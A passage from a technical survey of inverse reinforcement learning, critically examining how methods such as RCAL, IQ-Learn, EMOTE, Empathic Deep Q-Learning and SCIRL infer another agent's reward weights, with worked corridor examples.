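In the corridor, the penalty is lower for the wrong scores than for the true action values. The true values satisfy the classifier because going forward leads by 1.9 in B and 1.71 in A. They imply rewards of 9, −1, −1 and −1, whose average absolute size is 3. Scores of 1 for going forward and 0 for the other move also satisfy the classifier, and their average is 0.73. Shrinking the true values until the smaller gap is exactly 1 still leaves an average of 1.75. Removing the step cost makes the true reward sparse, but the wrong scores still have the lower penalty because it measures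 the size of the rewards, not how many are nonzero.

Random next states add a further distortion. Piot and colleagues would like to use a penalty that averages over next states before taking the absolute value. Their actual penalty takes the absolute value for each transition and then averages, which they note makes it at least as large as the preferred one. The difference pushes the values of the possible next states together, much as the squared error does in the double-sampling problem.

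RCAL imitated the demonstrator well. On the motorway, Piot and colleagues gave the algorithms 100 short random drives in addition to the demonstrations. RCAL then performed about as well as SCIRL, using 30 small decision trees where SCIRL used 3,645 features, and far better than the same classifier without the penalty. It also had the best results on 100 randomly generated decision problems, in which a tenth of the states had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. Both experiments measured the share of the demonstrator's value that the learned policy lost. The experimenters knew the true reward in every problem but didn't compare it with the implied one, so these results don't show whether the penalty brings the two closer.

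*IQ-Learn* does make that comparison. It trains a single Q-function that determines both the policy, through the soft-optimal rule, and the reward, which is Q minus the discounted soft maximum in the next state. When it learns only from recorded demonstrations, it minimises

−E[Q(s,a) − V(s)] + (1/4α) E[(Q(s,a) − γV(s′))²]

where V is the soft maximum and α sets the strength of the penalty. Q(s,a) − V(s) is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the observed action, so the first term is the standard loss for a classifier that predicts probabilities. The second term penalises the squared implied reward. IQ-Learn is thus close to RCAL, with probabilities in place of margins and squares in place of absolute values.

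The paper proves that its general objective has a unique solution when the penalty is strongly convex, as this one is. But the uniqueness comes from the penalty, which again favors small rewards. Suppose we hold the soft-optimal corridor agent's choice probabilities fixed and set the level of the scores in each cell to minimize the average squared reward over the agent's own record. The move to the pellet then gets an implied reward of 0.06, although the agent actually receives 9. Staying gets about −2 in B and −1.8 in A, so the implied rewards explain the agent's choices almost entirely as a dislike of staying.

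Against this stands an impressive set of correlations between the recovered and true rewards:

| Task | Correlation |
|---|---|
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 0.99 |
| Hopper (a one-legged robot) | 0.99 |
| LunarLander | 0.92 |
| Half-Cheetah (a running robot) | 0.86 |
| Pong | 0.67 |

On Hopper, two other imitation methods reached 0.90 and 0.72. In a small grid, IQ-Learn also recovered rewards very similar to those from maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, an established method, and ran more than three times as fast.

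For Hopper, at least, the correlation compares total rewards over whole episodes, which hides the errors that matter most here. Suppose the observer's scores are too high by c(s) in each state. The implied reward for a step from s to s′ is then wrong by c(s) − γc(s′). In a discounted total, the error at the end of one step cancels the error at the start of the next, so only c at the starting state remains. Episodes that start in the same state would all have totals that are wrong by the same amount, and the correlation would be perfect even if the rewards for individual steps were badly wrong. Without discounting, the errors don't fully cancel, but little remains per step when γ is close to 1. Correlation also ignores scale. The numbers are good evidence that the recovered reward can rank whole episodes, but much weaker evidence about the weight of any one feature. According to the paper,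 its rewards also depend on the dynamics of the environment, which prevents a simple transfer to a new one.

### An agent that acts on the inferred weights

Unlike most imitation studies, the sympathy study by Senadeera and colleagues needs the individual weights, because its learning agent adds another agent's inferred reward to its own. The other agent, which they call the independent agent, follows a fixed policy.

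Their Algorithm 2 trains a network to predict the independent agent's actions with a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities by the soft-optimal rule. Algorithm 5 then runs the reward regression on these scores, using the hard maximum of the next state's scores as that state's value. The learner assumes that both agents' rewards use the same features and differ only in their weights.

The raw weights have no natural unit, so the learner rescales them until their absolute values have the same sum as those of its own weights. It then trains on a sympathetic reward:

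R_symp = β R_own + (1 − β) R_other

where R_other uses the rescaled weights. The number β lies between 0 and 1 and measures selfishness. It rises when an action leads to a state that is better for the independent agent than for the learner, and falls when the state is worse for the independent agent. To decide this, the learner compares the highest classifier score in the next state with its own highest action value there. It then divides by the largest such difference among the states it could have reached, multiplies by a sensitivity c, and applies an S-shaped function to get β.

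This comparison depends on the level of the scores. The learner's own values come from rewards it has received, while the independent agent's come from a classifier. The formula for β, as printed, doesn't rescale the scores, so if every score were 100 points higher, the classifier would predict the same actions but the learner could become much more selfish. Rescaling the weights causes a related problem. In the gridworlds, the absolute values of the learner's own weights add up to 17, and the independent agent's weights are rescaled to match that total. An independent agent that cared only about its pellets would therefore get a pellet weight of 17 however much it wanted them.

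#### Pacman and the ghost

In the first experiment the learner plays Pacman in three mazes of different sizes. It earns 10 for each pellet, 100 for winning, and 50 for harming the ghost after eating a power pellet. It loses 500 if the ghost kills it, and 1 for each step on which nothing else happens. The ghost chases Pacman with probability 0.8 and moves at random otherwise.

The sympathetic Pacman won often and harmed the ghost less than a selfish one did. It also won more games, and Senadeera and colleagues suspect this is because always avoiding the ghost is a simpler policy to learn. Some fixed values of β also gave good results, but an experimenter would have to find them.

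The study reports these rescaled weights for the ghost, with their spread, in the two smaller mazes:

| Feature | Tiny maze | Small maze |
|---|---|---|
| Pacman eats a pellet | −29 ± 14 | −17 ± 20 |
| Pacman wins | −14 ± 18 | −17 ± 21 |
| Pacman harms the ghost | −290 ± 29 | −150 ± 38 |
| Ghost kills Pacman | 28 ± 10 | 75 ± 14 |
| Step | −257 ± 26 | −224 ± 28 |

The signs are plausible, and the weight for harm explains the learner's restraint. In the tiny maze, β averaged 0.27 when Pacman harmed the ghost, which made the sympathetic reward for harming it about 0.27 × 50 − 0.73 × 290 = −198.

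The sizes of the inferred rewards are harder to believe. In the tiny maze, an ordinary step is apparently almost as bad for the ghost as being eaten, and nine times as important as killing Pacman, its policy's only goal. If the learner weighted both agents equally, it would lose 129 points per step instead of 1. This time pressure could also have affected how the learner played, and the study doesn't separate that from the effect of sparing the ghost.

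The ghost's random moves could produce a large step weight even if the ghost has no dislike of time. Of its four available moves, the ghost makes its preferred move 85% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. A softmax that fits these frequencies scores the preferred move log 17 = 2.83 higher than each of the others in every state, whether the ghost is about to catch Pacman or is far away. If the highest score were 0 everywhere, the preferred move would always have an implied reward of 0 and every other move −2.83. The average would be −0.42 over all the moves the ghost makes, or −2.1 if each of the four moves counted once, as can happen when the learner stores each distinct transition only once. The rescaling then scales up the weights until their absolute values add up to 661, the same total as Pacman's, so a small error can grow into the hundreds.

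We can use the same frequencies to calculate the mismatch from combining softmax scores with a hard maximum. In these units, the soft maximum is 0.16 above the highest score, while the average score of the moves the ghost makes is 0.42 below it. The hard maximum matches neither a model that gives a bonus for randomness nor one in which the ghost's values allow for its random moves.

The loss in Algorithm 2 may make the gaps even less meaningful. It is 1 minus the predicted probability of the observed action, whereas most softmax classifiers use the logarithm of that probability. If the algorithm is correct as printed, this loss is smallest when the network puts all its probability on the most common action. The gaps would then keep growing during training, and their size would partly depend on when training stopped.

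#### The door

In the second experiment, two agents collect pellets of different colours in a gridworld. The learner earns 10 for each of its pellets and 5 for collecting them all, and loses 1 for each move. Only the learner can open the door, and it loses another 1 for doing so. In Gridworld 1, the independent agent is locked behind the door and can't reach any pellets. In Gridworld 2, it can move around, but one of its pellets is behind the door. It takes random actions 20% of the time.

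A selfish learner had no reason to help. In Gridworld 1, the sympathetic learner collected its own pellets and also opened the door. In Gridworld 2 it won about as often but opened the door slightly less. Raising the sensitivity c made it open the door more often and win less. The inferred weights were:

| Feature | Gridworld 1 | Gridworld 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent agent eats a pellet | 1.2 ± 0.4 | 3.2 ± 0.7 |
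| Learner eats a pellet | −1.7 ± 0.5 | −3.3 ± 0.8 |
| Door | 10.8 ± 1.3 | −2.3 ± 0.9 |
| Independent agent wins | −0.02 ± 0.6 | 0.2 ± 1.0 |
| Step | −1.9 ± 0.6 | −4.2 ± 0.8 |

Senadeera and colleagues attribute the change of sign to timing. In Gridworld 1, the locked-in agent benefits as soon as the door opens. In Gridworld 2, the agent may be anywhere when the door opens, so it benefits later, and the inference assigns the credit to the pellet instead.

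But the two door features also measure different things. In Gridworld 1 the feature is active only when the door first opens, so its weight is a reward for that event. In Gridworld 2 the feature stays active while the door is open, so its weight is a reward for every step spent with an open door. The two weights could differ in sign even if the independent agent valued doors the same way in both layouts.

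Timing is also a doubtful explanation on its own terms. If the agent wants pellets, the benefit of an open door is the pellets it has yet to eat, which belong in the value of the next state, and the regression subtracts that value. If the agent had expected the door to open, a correct Q would leave no reward for the opening itself. If the opening surprised the agent, the value of the next state would be higher than Q predicted, and the implied reward would be negative, as with the prize that opened a door to a valuable room. A weight of 10.8 therefore suggests either that the agent enjoys seeing doors open or that the classifier's scores didn't rise when the agent's prospects improved.

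The learner's helpfulness in Gridworld 1 depends on this weight. With c = 1, β averaged 0.29 for opening the door, so the sympathetic reward was 0.71 × 10.8 − 0.29 = 7.4. At the same β, opening a door to an empty room would earn the learner the same reward. In Gridworld 2, the study attributes the opening to the positive weight on the independent agent's pellets, which is closer to what an observer would hope for.

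### What the scores have to equal

The regression recovers the true weights in general only if the classifier's scores equal the agent's action values in order, scale and level. Accurate predictions of the agent's usual action establish only the order, at least in the states the observer has seen. If the agent is soft-optimal, accurate probabilities also establish the gaps between action values within each state, but only in units of the agent's temperature. A ghost that moves at random one time in five, whatever is at stake, is not soft-optimal.

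Even exact gaps are not enough to recover the reward. Suppose a classifier learns the corridor agent's gaps of 1.9 and 1.71 exactly, but its scores average zero in each cell. The scores are then ±0.95 in B and ±0.855 in A. Going from A to B has an implied reward of 0.855 − 0.9 × 0.95 = 0, so this step appears to carry no penalty. With one transition of each kind, the regression returns (2.09, −1.14), and the pellet's reward seems smaller than the penalty for two steps. The agent's choices cannot rule out these scores, because they predict the same probabilities as the true values.

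A scaling error does less damage. If every score were twice the true value, the observer would infer weights of (20, −2) and still know that a pellet is worth ten steps. The error would matter only when the observer compared these weights with another agent's, as the sympathetic learner has to do.

The levels of a trained network's scores depend on its starting weights, any penalty in its loss and how it generalises across states. A longer record of choices can't correct these levels, so the observer has to get them from another source. One source it always has is its own experience of what states are worth.

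## Second view: the other agent values outcomes much as the observer does

An observer that has experience in the same environment already has its own value function. It learned that function from rewards it received, so its values have a level and a scale, which a record of choices does not determine. If the observed agent wants roughly what the observer wants, the observer can use its own values in place of the agent's. This takes very little data, because the observer can value situations it has never seen the other agent face.

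### Putting the observer in the other agent's place

People feel afraid for someone on a tightrope because they would be afraid up there themselves. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, give this example and turn the idea into an algorithm. A robot learns Q from its own rewards in the usual way. After each step it constructs a state in which it and the other agent have swapped places, and it takes its own highest action value there as the other agent's value. A second network, which chooses the robot's actions, learns from the target

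β (r + γ max Q(s′,a′)) + (1 − β) γ max Q(s′_swap,a′)

where s′_swap is the next state with the two agents swapped and β measures selfishness. With β = 1 this is ordinary Q-learning.

In the first experiment, the robot shares a grid with a cat that wanders at random. The robot earns 1 for every step it keeps operating, and in a collision one of the two harms the other, depending on where each came from. A selfish robot often harmed the cat, which removed the only danger in the grid. Less selfish robots harmed it less but took longer to learn to survive. In the second experiment, a robot and a human collect batteries. The first battery is worth 1 to whoever takes it, the second 0.9, and so on. The robot shared most equally at β = 0.5.

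The robot's concern for the cat comes entirely from its own experience of collisions. The cat's random moves contain no evidence that it minds being hit, and the algorithm wouldn't use such evidence anyway. This helps prevent harm, because the robot can learn to avoid hurting cats without first watching them get hurt. But the algorithm assumes the cat's reward rather than inferring it. Bussmann and colleagues note that a robot may be rewarded for plugging itself into a wall while a cat is not, and that two people may disagree about whether a food is delicious or disgusting. They suggest using the robot's own values as a first guess about a new kind of agent and combining that guess with inverse reinforcement learning. *Combining Theory of Mind and Kindness for Self-Supervised Human-AI Alignment* (Hewson, 2024) makes a similar assumption for language models but doesn't develop a way to infer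 rewards.

### Why one's own values return one's own reward

An observer might go further and put its own Q into the reward regression. Its own values satisfy the Bellman equation for its own reward, so the average implied reward for a state and action is

Q_own(s,a) − γ E[V_own(s′)] = w_own·f(s,a)

So the regression returns the observer's own weights, w_own, whichever agent is observed. The agent's behaviour only determines which transitions are in the record. This holds as long as those transitions vary enough to separate the features, and as long as the observer uses expected features or instruments where outcomes are random.

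Suppose the observer in the corridor has weights of (10, −1) and watches an agent with weights of (−10, −1), which dislikes the pellet as much as the observer likes it. Reaching the goal from B gives this agent −11, while staying in the corridor forever is worth −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10, so it prefers to stay. If it is soft-optimal with a temperature of 1, it stays in B 73% of the time and steps into the goal 27% of the time. According to the observer's values, the implied reward is 9 for each move into the goal, which has features (1, 1), and −1 for every other move, which has features (0, 1). The regression returns (10, −1), so the observer wrongly concludes that the agent likes the pellet.

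If the agent never reached the goal, the record would contain only steps without a pellet. The observer would then correctly infer the step weight of −1 but could not determine the pellet weight. One accidental visit to the goal is enough to produce the false answer.

The temporal-difference errors are all exactly zero, so they don't reveal the mistake. To find it, the observer has to check whether its values predict the agent's choices. Those values predict that the agent will stay in B 13% of the time, but it actually stays 73% of the time.

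Using the agent's next action for the next-state value changes the inferred reward but doesn't correct it. When the agent stays in B twice in a row, the implied reward for the first stay is 7.1 − 0.9 × 7.1 = 0.71, but the true reward is −1 for both agents. The error arises because the observer's Q-values are calculated as if the observer will act well after the current action, and the agent stays in B again instead.

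Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, criticise Empathic Deep Q-Learning for implicitly assuming that both agents have similar tasks. Instead, they give the learner many Q-functions, each for a different randomly generated reward, and average an action's effect on the other agent's value over all of them. Their experiments use a grid where a person is trapped in a vat that the learner can smash. The learner earns 1 for reaching a goal, loses 0.01 per step, and gets no reward from the environment for a rescue. It still freed the person in more than 99% of episodes in all four layouts with someone to save, even when this required a detour. Empathic Deep Q-Learning did poorly in the layouts where a rescue required a detour.

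Random rewards work here because a trapped agent can't reach the states with the highest reward, whichever those are, so freedom is valuable under almost any reward. But random rewards don't provide information about what a particular person wants. Putting one of these Q-functions into the regression would return the random reward it was based on.

### Borrowing only the values of states

The observer can make a weaker assumption by taking the values of next states from its own experience and the values of current actions from the agent's behaviour. The implied reward is then

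y = Q_behaviour(s,a) − γV_own(s′)

The two terms must be measured from the same baseline. The centred classifier scores from the first view give 0.855 for going forward from A, but the observer's own V(B) is 9, so combining them would give the step an implied reward of 0.855 − 8.1 = −7.2 instead of −1. The observer can avoid this by also using its own value for the current state. It sets the value of the agent's best action there to V_own(s) and places the other actions below it by the gaps inferred from the agent's choices.

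This version can detect a difference in taste. Suppose the observed agent shares the observer's weights of (10, −1) but also enjoys ringing a bell in A, which is worth 1 to it and leaves it in A. Ringing is then worth 1 − 1 + 0.9 × 7.1 = 6.39 to the agent. Going forward is still better, at 7.1, so the two agents agree on the value of every cell. The observer doesn't care about the bell, so its own Q would give the bell a weight of 0. But if the agent is soft-optimal with a temperature of 1, its choices show that it values ringing only 0.71 less than going forward. The observer therefore computes a value of 7.1 − 0.71 = 6.39 for ringing, which implies a reward of 6.39 − 0.9 × 7.1 = 0. Each step has a reward of −1, so the observer correctly infers that the bell is worth 1 to the agent.

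The observer can learn about the bell because the bell never affects where the agent is going. The weaker assumption fails for the pellet, which does affect it. For the agent that hates pellets, the choices show that going forward from B is worth 1 less than staying, and that the two moves from A are equally good. These differences and the observer's values of 9 for B and 7.1 for A, applied to one transition of each kind, give weights of about (7.8, 0.2). The observer still believes that the agent wants the pellet, but this time temporal-difference errors of up to 1.2 remain, so it has some reason to doubt the answer.

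The temperature is another source of error. If the agent with the bell chose with a temperature of 2, the gaps in its choices would be half as large, and the observer would overestimate the rewards for both ringing and staying. Borrowing state values sets the level of the agent's values but doesn't convert the gaps between its actions to the observer's units.

### EMOTE: finding a state that would make the observer act the same way

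After their sympathy study, Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues looked for a way to model agents with different goals. *EMOTE*, presented in 2024, gives the example of someone who loves chocolate and dislikes liquorice watching another person enjoy liquorice. The observer can understand that enjoyment by imagining that the liquorice is chocolate. The method assumes that the two agents are analogous, meaning that for every feature one agent values, the other values some feature to a similar degree.

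The learner, who is the observer here, trains its own Q on its own rewards. To model the other agent, which follows a fixed policy, it takes four steps:

1. An imagination network receives the other agent's state s and outputs an altered state s_e, called the empathetic state.
2. A copy of the learner's own Q evaluates the actions in s_e.
3. The learner treats these numbers as the other agent's action values in s.
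4. It subtracts the discounted maximum value in the next state, calculated in the same way, to get the other agent's reward.

Only the imagination network learns from the other agent's behaviour. Its loss is

(1 − δ) × (−log π(a|s_e)) + δ × |s − s_e|

where π(a|s_e) is the probability that the learner's Q gives to the observed action under the soft-optimal rule, and |s − s_e| is the total size of the changes to the state. The first term is small when the learner would have done the same in the empathetic state. The second keeps the changes small, so that walls remain walls. The number δ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance.

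If a coin replaced the pellet in a corridor, a good imagination network would redraw the coin as a pellet. The learner's values would then imply that the coin is worth 10 and each step −1. Unlike the sympathy study's weights, these values need no rescaling. But the method assumes the scale of the other agent's reward, so the learner would still infer 10 and −1 if the coin were really worth 20 and each step −2.

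For some agents, no suitable empathetic state exists. In the original corridor, the learner prefers to go forward from both cells, so redrawing one cell as the other can't explain an agent that prefers to stay. The network would keep predicting that agent badly, which at least reveals the problem.

#### Does EMOTE find a unique reward?

Senadeera and colleagues claim that their method infers a unique reward. They argue that the other agent's estimated Q converges when the learner's own Q does, and that each Q corresponds to exactly one reward. The second point is true, since the reward follows from Q by subtraction. But an empathetic state only has to be one where the learner's best action matches the observed action, and many states can satisfy that.

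The corridor has several such solutions. Suppose the observed agent always goes forward, as the learner would from either cell. These three imagination networks all predict its best action correctly, but the regression on its two moves gives different weights:

| Cells as imagined | Inferred pellet weight | Inferred step weight |
|---|---|---|
| A as A, B as B | 10 | −1 |
| Both as B | 8.1 | 0.9 |
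| Both as A | 6.39 | 0.71 |

The last two are wrong because the imagined next state doesn't follow from the imagined current state. If the learner imagines both cells as B, the agent seems to go forward from B and arrive in B again, but going forward from B ends the episode. The subtraction gives 9 − 0.9 × 9 = 0.9 for this step. The loss doesn't require the imagined next state to be the one that the action would lead to.

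The first term of the loss is slightly lower for the wrong empathetic state. The learner's preference for going forward is stronger in B than in A, so imagining A as B reduces the prediction loss for that move from 0.166 to 0.139. The penalty on changes has to outweigh this reduction. If the network codes A as 0 and B as 1, the penalty is large enough when δ is above about 0.03. The choice among empathetic states therefore depends on δ and on how the programmer encodes the state.

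Senadeera and colleagues found that high values of δ worked best in practice, partly because they preserved walls and floors. They also warn that as δ approaches 1, the empathetic state becomes the original state and the inferred rewards approach the learner's own. The method then makes the same assumption as Empathic Deep Q-Learning.

#### How EMOTE compares with other methods

In the first experiment, a learner shares a grid with two other agents, and each collects pellets of its own colour. The learner gains nothing by stepping on the others' pellets, but doing so may shorten its route. Its training reward includes the rewards it infers for the others, so if it infers them well, it should learn to leave their pellets alone.

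| Method | Games won | First agent's pellets taken | Second agent's pellets taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish learner | 0.95 | 2.38 | 1.66 |
| EMOTE, feature by feature | 0.93 | 1.88 | 1.25 |
| EMOTE, whole image | 0.93 | 1.75 | 1.08 |
| CSI | 0.87 | 1.87 | 1.33 |
| SCIRL | 0.96 | 2.29 | 1.72 |
| Relative entropy | 0.94 | 1.90 | 1.26 |
| Hand-written colour swap | 0.91 | 1.75 | 1.08 |

Relative entropy is an inverse method that compares the agent's trajectories with those of a random policy. The colour swap replaces the imagination network with a hand-written rule that turns the other agent's pellets into the learner's. The pellet counts have margins of error of 0.3 or more, so they don't distinguish the feature version of EMOTE, CSI and relative entropy from one another. The image version of EMOTE did as well as the colour swap, but its lead over CSI is also within the margins of error.

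The second set of experiments replaces the classifier in the sympathy framework with EMOTE. The two assistive games have the same arrangement as the sympathy study's two door gridworlds, and the learner opens the door by stepping on a button. In the two adversarial games, the other agent can harm the learner, but after stepping on a button the learner can harm the other agent for a while and earn points for doing so.

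| Game and measure | Selfish | Original sympathy method | EMOTE, feature by feature | EMOTE, whole image | Hand-written swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive 1, door opened | 0.44 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Assistive 2, door opened | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Adversarial 1, harm done | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Adversarial 2, harm done | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

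The clearest gain over the original method was in the first adversarial game, where harm fell by about half or more and the learner also won more often. In the second assistive game, EMOTE opened the door about twice as often as the original method, but still in only about 40% of games, with margins of up to 0.15.

EMOTE opened that door more often than the hand-written rule did, even though the rule encodes the intended analogy. One possible reason is that the imagination network sometimes redrew the button as one of the learner's pellets, apparently because the other agent was heading for the door behind it. This was an error, since the other agent can't press the button and has no reason to value it, but it could have made the learner more helpful.

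Senadeera and colleagues also report that EMOTE infers steadier rewards than the original method. EMOTE's rewards were similar in both layouts, while the original method's weight for opening the door changed sign between them, as in the sympathy study. The researchers judge the inferred rewards by comparing them with the learner's own, which they kept the same across layouts. A method that returned the learner's own rewards would pass this test perfectly. The stability shows that EMOTE is less sensitive to the layout, but not that its rewards are closer to the other agent's.

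Better evidence comes from the adversarial games. A status of 1 means that the learner has pressed the button and can harm the other agent, and 0 means that the other agent can harm the learner. In the first game, the imagination network turned a status of 0 into 0.76 on average, and a status of 1 into 0.24. It had learned that the other agent, when it can do harm, behaves much as the learner does when the learner can. An observer that merely projected its own situation onto the other agent would not have reversed the values.

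Senadeera and colleagues expect the method to fail when the other agent's goals are more complex than the learner's, or entirely different, such as exploring while the learner collects. In *EMOTE* (2023), the earlier version of the paper, Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues add that the two parts of the loss can't both reach zero, which makes stable training difficult, and that each additional agent needs its own imagination network.

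### People who already know what the other person likes

People don't always use their own preferences to understand others. In *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain*, Collette, Pauli and colleagues (2017) analysed the behaviour and brain scans of 43 participants who watched other players choose between slot machines. Each machine dispensed three foods with different, hidden probabilities. One player had food preferences similar to the participant's, and the other had dissimilar ones. The participants saw which machine each player chose but never which food came out. On a third of the trials they chose a machine themselves, knowing that they might have to eat the result.

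Participants picked their own best machine equally often after watching either player, although they did slightly worse overall with the dissimilar one. A model that infers the foods in each machine explained their choices better than one that copies the player, even when the copying model could reverse a dissimilar player's preferences. In the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, a region involved in thinking about other minds, activity rose with a machine's value to the player. This was true for both players, so the activity did not reflect the participants' own tastes.

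The study uses the term inverse reinforcement learning for this task, but the unknown differs from the one in the reward regression. Before the slot machines appeared, the participants watched each player choose directly between pairs of foods, and all of them could rank that player's preferences correctly. They used these known preferences to infer what the machines contained. The observer in the corridor, by contrast, knows where each move leads and has to infer the preferences. The experiment shows that people can set aside their own values once they know someone else's, but it doesn't show how well they could infer those values from the slot-machine choices alone.

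### Judging what happens to others by one's own reward

An agent can also take others into account without inferring their rewards at all. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, have each agent learn to predict its own reward for a transition and then apply that prediction to the transitions of others. One of their two methods also computes a temporal-difference error for another agent j:

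δ = r̂ + γV_own(o′_j) − V_own(o_j)

where r̂ is the predicted reward, and o_j and o′_j are agent j's observations before and after the step. This looks like the error in the reward regression, but the agent doesn't minimise it to find a reward. It uses the error as a score for how much better the step went than it would have expected in the other agent's place, and it favours actions of its own that go with high scores.

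The main experiments give every agent the same reward function, so the predictions can be accurate. In one game, some agents must pull a lever, which lowers their reward by 1, so that others can leave through a door and earn 10. Selfish learners never pull it. Agents using the best self-referenced methods reached the highest possible total reward, as did agents that could see one another's true rewards. In a second game, where agents clean a river so that apples will grow, one self-referenced method produced more apples than its counterpart with true rewards and more than doubled the reward of the lowest-earning agent. In a third game, where agents must leave apples to regrow, access to true rewards gave a higher total.

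The experiments also show that an agent can predict another's rewards accurately from its own and still be misled by its own state values. When each agent could see only a small window of the map, its predictions of others' rewards remained accurate, with correlations of 0.98 to 0.99. But agents using the memoryless version of the method that had previously divided the cleaning best now earned nothing. This method adds the agent's own value for the other's next observation, and that value was misleading when the observation was a small window in an unfamiliar part of the map. Without this addition, the agents recovered slightly, to 111 apples. Agents with access to true rewards also earned nothing when they used the same addition. An observer that uses its own next-state values in its regression runs the same risk, even if it shares the other agent's tastes exactly.

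Mohamed and colleagues also made two of the five river agents value an apple at 2 instead of 1. The others could not detect this, because each agent values another's apple as if it were its own. The self-referenced agents still left their poorest member better off than agents that could see the true rewards did. But even the agents that could see the true rewards didn't give more apples to those who valued them more, so not knowing about the difference did no harm here. The result supports using one's own reward to encourage cooperation, but the experiment didn't test how much harm the wrong reward would do where the difference matters.

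When agents earn rewards from different events, Mohamed and colleagues suggest that the observer start with its own reward model and correct it from the other agent's behaviour. Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026) test a related idea in *Artificial Empathy*, using values instead of rewards. Their system starts with the networks of an agent trained to collect food and adjusts them to predict a different agent, which is heading for an edge of the grid. The training penalizes large departures from the original networks. The system receives only the changing grid, which also contains a decoy that moves at random, and not the other agent's rewards or actions. The adjusted system learned to play the edge game far better than a random walker and almost as well as the agent it had watched.

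This shows that an observer can start from its own values and still learn to predict an agent with another goal. The test measured only how well the system played. The system's training penalises uncertainty about which action the agent will take, which widens the gaps between the estimated values even if the agent's real preferences are weak. An observer that used those values in the reward regression would get the size of the rewards wrong.

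## Third view: value is the sum of features the agent goes on to meet

If the reward at each step is linear in the features, w·f, then the value of everything the agent collects later is w times the discounted sum of the features it meets. The observer can measure that sum from the agent's paths without seeing any rewards, so it doesn't have to find the value function separately. Only the weights w are unknown, and on the third view the observer infers them from the agent's choices.

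### Adding up the features ahead

The sums are the successor features, which Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced to let a learner reuse what it knows when its reward changes. For a state s and action a,

Ψ(s,a) = E[f₀ + γf₁ + γ²f₂ + …]

where f₀ holds the features of the present step, f₁ those of the next, and so on, as long as the agent continues in its usual way. Ψ has one component per feature, and the action values follow from it directly:

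Q(s,a) = w·Ψ(s,a)

*Grid Cells as Spectral Successor Features* (2026) points out that Ψ depends on the features of everything that can follow a state and action, so in general a learner can't compute it from the present features alone and has to learn it. Temporal-difference learning works here because each component of Ψ is the action-value function of an imaginary agent rewarded only by that feature. After each observed step, the observer moves Ψ(s,a) part of the way towards f + γΨ(s′,a′), where a′ is the action the agent took next. According to *Near-Minimax-Optimal Rates for Asynchronous TD Learning with Markovian Data* (2026), one observed chain of states is enough to estimate all the components at once.

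Suppose the agent in the corridor always goes forward, and the observer starts with Ψ at zero and moves halfway to the target each time. After the first episode, Ψ(A, forward) is (0, 0.5) and Ψ(B, forward) is (0.5, 0.5). In the second episode, the target for A is (0, 1) + 0.9 × (0.5, 0.5) = (0.45, 1.45), so Ψ(A, forward) rises to about (0.23, 0.98). It eventually settles at (0.9, 1.9). The record contains no staying moves, but an observer that knows that staying leaves the agent where it was can work out their successor features too:

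| Move | Features (pellet, step) | Successor features | Value under weights (10, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, forward | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 9 |
| B, stay | (0, 1) | (0.9, 1.9) | 7.1 |
| A, forward | (0, 1) | (0.9, 1.9) | 7.1 |
| A, stay | (0, 1) | (0.81, 2.71) | 5.39 |

The true weights reproduce the agent's true values. The table also rules out some of the mistakes possible on the first view, where the observer reads a classifier's scores as values. Staying in B and going forward from A have the same successor features, so they must have the same value whatever the weights are. On the first view, their centred scores were −0.95 and 0.855.

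### What a preference for going forward reveals

The agent prefers going forward from B to staying there, so

w₁ + w₂ > 0.9w₁ + 1.9w₂

which simplifies to w₁ > 9w₂. The preference in A gives 0.9w₁ + 1.9w₂ > 0.81w₁ + 2.71w₂, which simplifies to the same thing. All the observer learns from an agent that always goes forward is that the pellet weight is more than nine times the step weight.

The true weights satisfy the inequality, but so do many others, including (1, 0), for an agent that doesn't mind walking, and (0, −1), for one that doesn't care about pellets and only wants the episode to end. Even (−5, −1) satisfies it. An agent with those weights dislikes the pellet, but taking it gives a total of −6, whereas staying in the corridor forever would give −10. The inequality does exclude the first view's weights of (0.9, 0.1), which lie exactly on the boundary.

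The strength of the preferences helps less than one might hope. Suppose the agent's choices reveal the exact gaps between its action values, 1.9 in B and 1.71 in A. The observer then has two equations:

0.1w₁ − 0.9w₂ = 1.9
0.09w₁ − 0.81w₂ = 1.71

The second equation is 0.9 times the first. Both reduce to w₁ − 9w₂ = 19, which holds for (10, −1) but also for (19, 0) and (1, −2). This is because under weights of (9, 1), every action in the corridor is worth exactly 10 however the agent continues, so the observer can add any multiple of (9, 1) to the weights without changing any preference. This general limit on what behaviour can identify applies even though the observer has only two unknowns and knows Ψ perfectly.

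The reward regression can't help the observer choose among these weights. For any w, the values w·Ψ satisfy the Bellman equation, so the average temporal-difference error is zero and the regression returns the weights the observer started with. On this view, temporal-difference errors are useful for learning Ψ, but the observer has to infer the weights from the agent's choices.

A learner can perform well without finding out which reward weights are right, by matching the demonstrator's expected successor features. *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching* (2024) considers all rewards w·f whose weights have a length of at most B. If the learner's expected successor features are within a distance d of the demonstrator's, then under any of these rewards its expected return is at most B × d below the demonstrator's.

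### SCIRL: a classifier that scores actions by their successor features

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Structured Classification* (Klein, Geist and colleagues, 2012) combines these pieces in SCIRL, the algorithm mentioned under the first view as a rival to CSI. The paper calls successor features "feature expectations". The observer first estimates Ψ for the demonstrator, then trains a classifier to predict the demonstrator's actions. The classifier must score each action as w·Ψ(s,a), and the learned weights w are the reward weights. The observer doesn't have to solve a control problem for each candidate reward, because estimating Ψ only requires evaluating the demonstrator's existing policy.

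The accompanying theorem bounds the same gap as CSI's, which is how far the demonstrator falls short of the best achievable value under the recovered reward. On average, the gap is at most

C / (1 − γ) × (ε_Q + 2γ ε_C R_max / (1 − γ))

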